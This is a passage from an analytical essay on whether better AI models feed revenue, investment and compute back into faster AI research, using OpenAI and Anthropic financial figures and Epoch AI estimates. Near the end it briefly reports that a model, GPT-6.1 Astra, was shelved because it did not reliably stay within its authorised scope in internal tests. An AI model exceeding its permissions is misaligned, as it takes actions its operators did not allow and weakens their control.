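Post-training explains this. Until recently, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers learned to use post-training much more effectively in reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

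So a developer can improve its best model without a larger final run, at least once. This counts against the strict claim that capability stops improving whenever training compute stops growing. But developing GPT-5, including the research behind it, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI lacked the time and experiment compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

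The case is therefore compatible with the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's models. When research compute nearly doubles and the final run shrinks, a company can run more experiments near the size of its main model. Even if labour and such experiments were perfect complements, research could have sped up that year.

The new methods also used increasing amounts of compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at one percent of pre-training compute would match it within eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would roughly double total training compute, and tripling it again would nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The smaller run was possible partly because post-training had started with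 so little compute.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment. Researchers could train models with controlled combinations of old and new data and algorithms, to learn how much progress comes from data. They could randomly give research teams different compute budgets and compare what the teams discover. They could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If results from small runs predict results from large ones well, a shortage of compute matters less.

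Only a few companies could afford the last test, because checking an algorithm at frontier scale takes a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill also suggest using the historical record, for example to see whether most advances come from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

Some of this evidence now exists. In their scaling runs, a small version of the third experiment, Gundlach and colleagues found that a small test would have badly underestimated the Transformer. In the NanoGPT study by METR (2026), the AI agent's spending covered both its own running costs and the chips for its experiments. Its progress levelled off within a single run even as that spending rose, so on that task it seems to have run short of ideas before compute. But the study does not test whether labour can substitute for compute, because that would require adding labour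 while holding experiment compute fixed.

The most direct test would be to assign compute budgets at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making this cheaper by using AI labour instead of people. One group of AI agents could get ten times the running budget of another, with the same chips for experiments. If the larger budget supplied ten times the labour, research effort would rise about 1.4-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.2-fold at 2.58, a difference that a moderately large trial could detect. If labour rose only 1.7-fold, research effort at the two elasticities would differ by about 5 percent, and chance variation in research outcomes would hide the difference.

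The trial would also need a group with the original agents and ten times the chips. Without that group, researchers couldn't distinguish agents that keep repeating one another's ideas from agents that are waiting for compute.

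## How much of the compute is paid for by revenue

Revenue covered 38 percent of OpenAI's operating costs in 2025. At Anthropic it covered 96 percent in the first half of 2026, up from 35 percent a year earlier. At least for the chips already running, the money for compute therefore came mostly from investors at OpenAI and almost entirely from sales at Anthropic.

### Revenue and compute spending since 2024

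The figures vary in reliability. Anthropic's annual revenue and losses, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, come from its prospectus, where annual accounts must be audited. Its half-year and quarterly figures are the company's own, and interim figures are usually unaudited. OpenAI has postponed its share offering to 2027, so its figures come from a leak. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) describes the leaked accounts as audited and says the *Financial Times* verified them independently.

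Some of the compute figures are even less reliable. Those for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 are Epoch AI's interpretations of press reports about internal company numbers. For OpenAI in 2025, the table uses the $16.6 billion that the company paid Microsoft for research and for serving customers. This excludes payments to any other suppliers and may include some fees that are not for compute. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

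| | Revenue | Compute | Operating loss | Revenue ÷ compute | Compute covered after other costs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | about 6.8 | 8.8 | 54% | 0% | Leaked accounts; compute from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | about 16.6 | 20.9 | 79% | 0% | Leaked accounts |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.4 | at most 3.4 | 3.0 | at least 11% | at most 11% | Audited; compute limit calculated from total costs |
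| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | about 6.8 | 8.1 | 67% | 0% | Audited; compute from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 0.7 | 182% | 92% | Company figures |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | about 9.8 | 0.6 | 173% | 94% | Company figures |

Dividing revenue by compute gives the most that customers could have paid for. But a company also has to pay its staff and the partners who resell its models. The next-to-last column therefore subtracts all other operating costs from revenue first:

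$$\text{share covered} = 1 - \frac{\text{operating loss}}{\text{compute spending}}$$

A zero means other costs had already used up the revenue. By this stricter measure, investors paid for all of OpenAI's compute in both years. At Anthropic, the share of compute that customers paid for rose from 8 percent in the first half of 2025 to 92 percent a year later.

Operating losses also include non-cash costs, such as pay in shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Part of the improvement came from the timing of payments to suppliers and from customers, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. OpenAI's operating loss is only a rough guide to the cash it used and probably overstates it.

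Much of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, while total revenue over the preceding twelve months had grown about 13-fold. We would expect this if better models led customers to use them more, although some may simply have learned to use Claude for more of their work.

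### From this quarter's sales to next year's chips

Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its compute spending grew about 77 percent, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.73. About $5 billion of the third-quarter compute bill was for capacity under short-term commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

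This is the closest thing to a direct observation of the loop. Anthropic's sales had more than doubled in the previous quarter, customers wanted more than it could supply, and it bought chips at short notice despite their higher price. It could therefore adjust about half of its compute spending in response to recent demand, while the rest depended largely on decisions made at least a year earlier.

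Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its current revenue. They total about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and some of the contracts run until 2045. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five compute deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. At an annual rate, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion and its costs other than compute were about $31 billion. To pay for the five deals and those other costs from revenue, it would need roughly twice its third-quarter revenue. Two more quarters of 47 percent growth would be enough, but at 10 percent a quarter it would take almost two years.

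Anthropic's income is also less certain than its bills. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports that from 2027 Anthropic can end its SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice, but it has to pay for other capacity whether it uses it or not.

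Companies can also add compute only as fast as suppliers can finish data centres and deliver chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, while Anthropic's compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. Anthropic was therefore taking a larger share of the supply, paying higher prices, or both.

### Whether investors' money belongs to the loop

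OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion about two months later, at a valuation of $965 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). By the end of June, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its operations had brought in only $3.9 billion in the preceding six months, so nearly all of this money must have come from investors. Interest on it exceeded $1 billion in that half-year, more than the company's operating loss.

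Investment on this scale may show that the loop from better models to revenue to more compute is not yet closed. Investors may be betting on what AI will be worth in ten years, and they might have financed the same data centres if the latest model had been somewhat worse. Alternatively, they may be responding to revenue growth. In that case, a better model raises their expectations and so leads to more compute sooner than if the company had to save up its profits.

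The difference can be put into the loop-gain calculation. Let $s$ be the share of a company's spending that revenue covers, $\varepsilon_R$ the elasticity of revenue to capability, and $\varepsilon_F$ the elasticity of outside funding to capability. The elasticity of the whole budget is then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{budget}} = s\,\varepsilon_R + (1-s)\,\varepsilon_F$$

If investors ignore how good the models are, $\varepsilon_F$ is zero and only the first term remains. If funding responds as strongly as revenue does, the budget has the same elasticity as revenue. If funding responds more strongly than revenue because investors expect recent growth to continue, the budget does too.

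Whether investors respond to revenue growth matters a great deal for OpenAI. The earlier worked example assumed that compute spending grows in proportion to revenue, which gave OpenAI revenue terms of 0.87 in total. If investors don't respond and $s$ is 38 percent, those terms shrink to 0.33. Adding the research loop's 0.59 gives 0.92, just below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If they do respond, the sum stays at about 1.5. For Anthropic, with $s$ at 96 percent, investors' response hardly changes the result. The inputs are too rough to show which side of the threshold OpenAI is on, but investors' behaviour could decide it.

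Anthropic's history supports part of each reading. When it ordered much of the compute it used in the first half of 2026, its half-yearly revenue was at most $1.2 billion, or 13 percent of its eventual compute bill for that half. It could not have placed those orders if it had been limited to its earnings. Investors and suppliers made the orders possible because they expected revenue to grow, and customers' payments later covered most of the bill.

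Some of the investors are also suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Critics call such arrangements circular. A supplier may keep financing a good customer for reasons unrelated to the quality of the customer's models, which would lower $\varepsilon_F$. But nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these companies see changes in demand sooner than most investors and can respond to them.

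### How funding responds to a revenue surprise

One way to test whether revenue drives funding is to look at how funding changes when revenue differs from what investors expected. This is a better test than whether the two rise together, because enthusiasm about AI could drive both. If a company sells 10 percent more than forecast and can then raise more money or order more chips than it had planned, revenue is affecting funding by changing investors' expectations. If its plans stay the same, investors are probably basing their decisions on some other belief.

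OpenAI is one such case. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that the company's 2025 revenue of $13 billion beat its $10 billion target. The $122 billion round followed within three months of year-end. This order of events fits the expectations reading, but nobody knows how much OpenAI would have raised if it had only met its target. Investors may also have known about the strong sales long before the year ended.

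In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event, some current and prospective investors lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. If Anthropic sold 5 percent of its shares, it would raise $75 billion at the lower valuation instead of $100 billion. The $25 billion difference would pay for about two and a half quarters of compute at the third-quarter rate.

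This suggests that company accounts do affect the supply of capital. But investors were losing confidence in the whole industry at the time. Shares in the data-centre companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30 percent that month, amid worries about debt and the cost of AI expansion, so Anthropic's own results probably do not explain all of the fall in its valuation.

Valuations have also stayed fairly close to revenue. Anthropic's spring funding round valued it at about 21 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion. The reduced figure of $1.5 trillion was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Two valuations are weak evidence, particularly since one is a price investors paid and the other is an opinion. But if the valuations were bets on the distant future, there would be no obvious reason for them to follow current sales so closely.

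Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could run the test every quarter. Analysts would publish revenue forecasts before each report, and company filings would show new compute commitments afterwards. Researchers could use the share prices of chip and data-centre companies to control for industry-wide changes. The loop includes all funding that would not have arrived without a better model, so researchers would not need to separate investors who react to sales from those who react to an impressive new model.

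### Where the chips go

More compute helps build the next model only if some of it is used for research. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years.

To separate experiments from final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The estimate, which excludes smaller preparatory runs, was roughly $0.5 billion, or about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI counts as research and training compute for 2024. Final runs may account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because they keep chips busy while experiments often leave them partly idle.

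Epoch AI finds that final training runs were also a small share of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on compute as either of them, and Epoch AI explains that a company at the frontier has to test many plausible directions to find out which ones work.

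Later figures allow a comparison of research with serving customers, though not of experiments with final runs.

| | Serving customers, including free use | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | 36% | 64% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 49% | 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 34% | 66% |

The Anthropic rows use estimates by Tom's Hardware, in which the research share is a minimum. Between the two periods, Anthropic's compute spending rose by $6.6 billion, and at least $4.7 billion of that (71 percent) went to research, training and internal use. Most of the extra compute was therefore available for building better models. OpenAI's research share seems to have fallen, although its two rows come from different kinds of data.

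Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training models and for running them. A developer can reach a given level of performance by training a better model or by running a weaker one for longer on each answer, so if one activity takes nearly all the compute, shifting some to the other usually helps. OpenAI roughly matched this split at one point, when it was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year. Training a typical large model on 10 trillion tokens took as much compute as generating 30 trillion. The argument does not cover experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

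A surge in demand can take chips away from research. In March 2025 a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million users in one hour. To cope, OpenAI borrowed computing capacity from its research division and delayed some new features, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. Anthropic had five major outages in March 2026, when it was also short of capacity.

Based on Anthropic's accounts, each dollar of compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $6.80 of revenue, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. Chips used for research are already paid for, so moving a billion dollars' worth of them to customers on the same terms would have given Anthropic about $5.5 billion more to spend on later compute. It kept two thirds of its compute for research and internal use, even though customers were asking for more.

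The average probably overstates what additional customers would have paid, since Anthropic might have had to lower its prices to sell that much more. Even at half the average, the company was giving up more than $2.50 of income for each dollar of compute it kept for research. That makes sense only if it expects research to earn more later or to keep customers from leaving for a competitor. Its choice is evidence that it considers research compute very valuable, but not that AI assistance makes it valuable, because human researchers need the same chips.

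AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that in 2027 the leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating training data, and only 5 to 10 percent for running AI researchers. So even in a scenario where AI does most of the research, most of the compute that revenue pays for would go to uses other than running AI researchers.

### Models that companies use but do not sell

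A company can use a model for research without selling it widely. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Sales to so few users probably added little to revenue. But in the April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees reported a fourfold speed-up with Mythos Preview. Even if they exaggerated, the model was helping with research while most customers could not buy it.

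Anthropic has been fairly open about its internal use of AI. It reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its code in September 2026, and it warns investors in its prospectus that using AI to accelerate its research may make its models improve faster than its safety work does. Neither statement separates the models it sells from those it uses only internally, so outsiders cannot tell how much the internal-only models contribute.

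OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a less certain example. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore lost the income it could have expected from the model. A model that exceeds its permissions is risky for a company's own researchers too, and when OpenAI disclosed the rapid growth of its internal coding assistants, it did not identify which models they run on. GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed little to either loop.

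A safety measure that restricts sales therefore cuts revenue but leaves the research loop running, while one that delays training slows both loops. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

If a company doesn't sell a model, customers of its older models or investors have to pay for the chips that run it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. That would pay its compute bill for nearly four years at the third-quarter rate, but for only a little over a year if the bill kept growing fourfold annually. Anthropic could keep its best model to itself for several rounds of research, but it would need growing sales or new investors to keep expanding its compute at that pace for longer.
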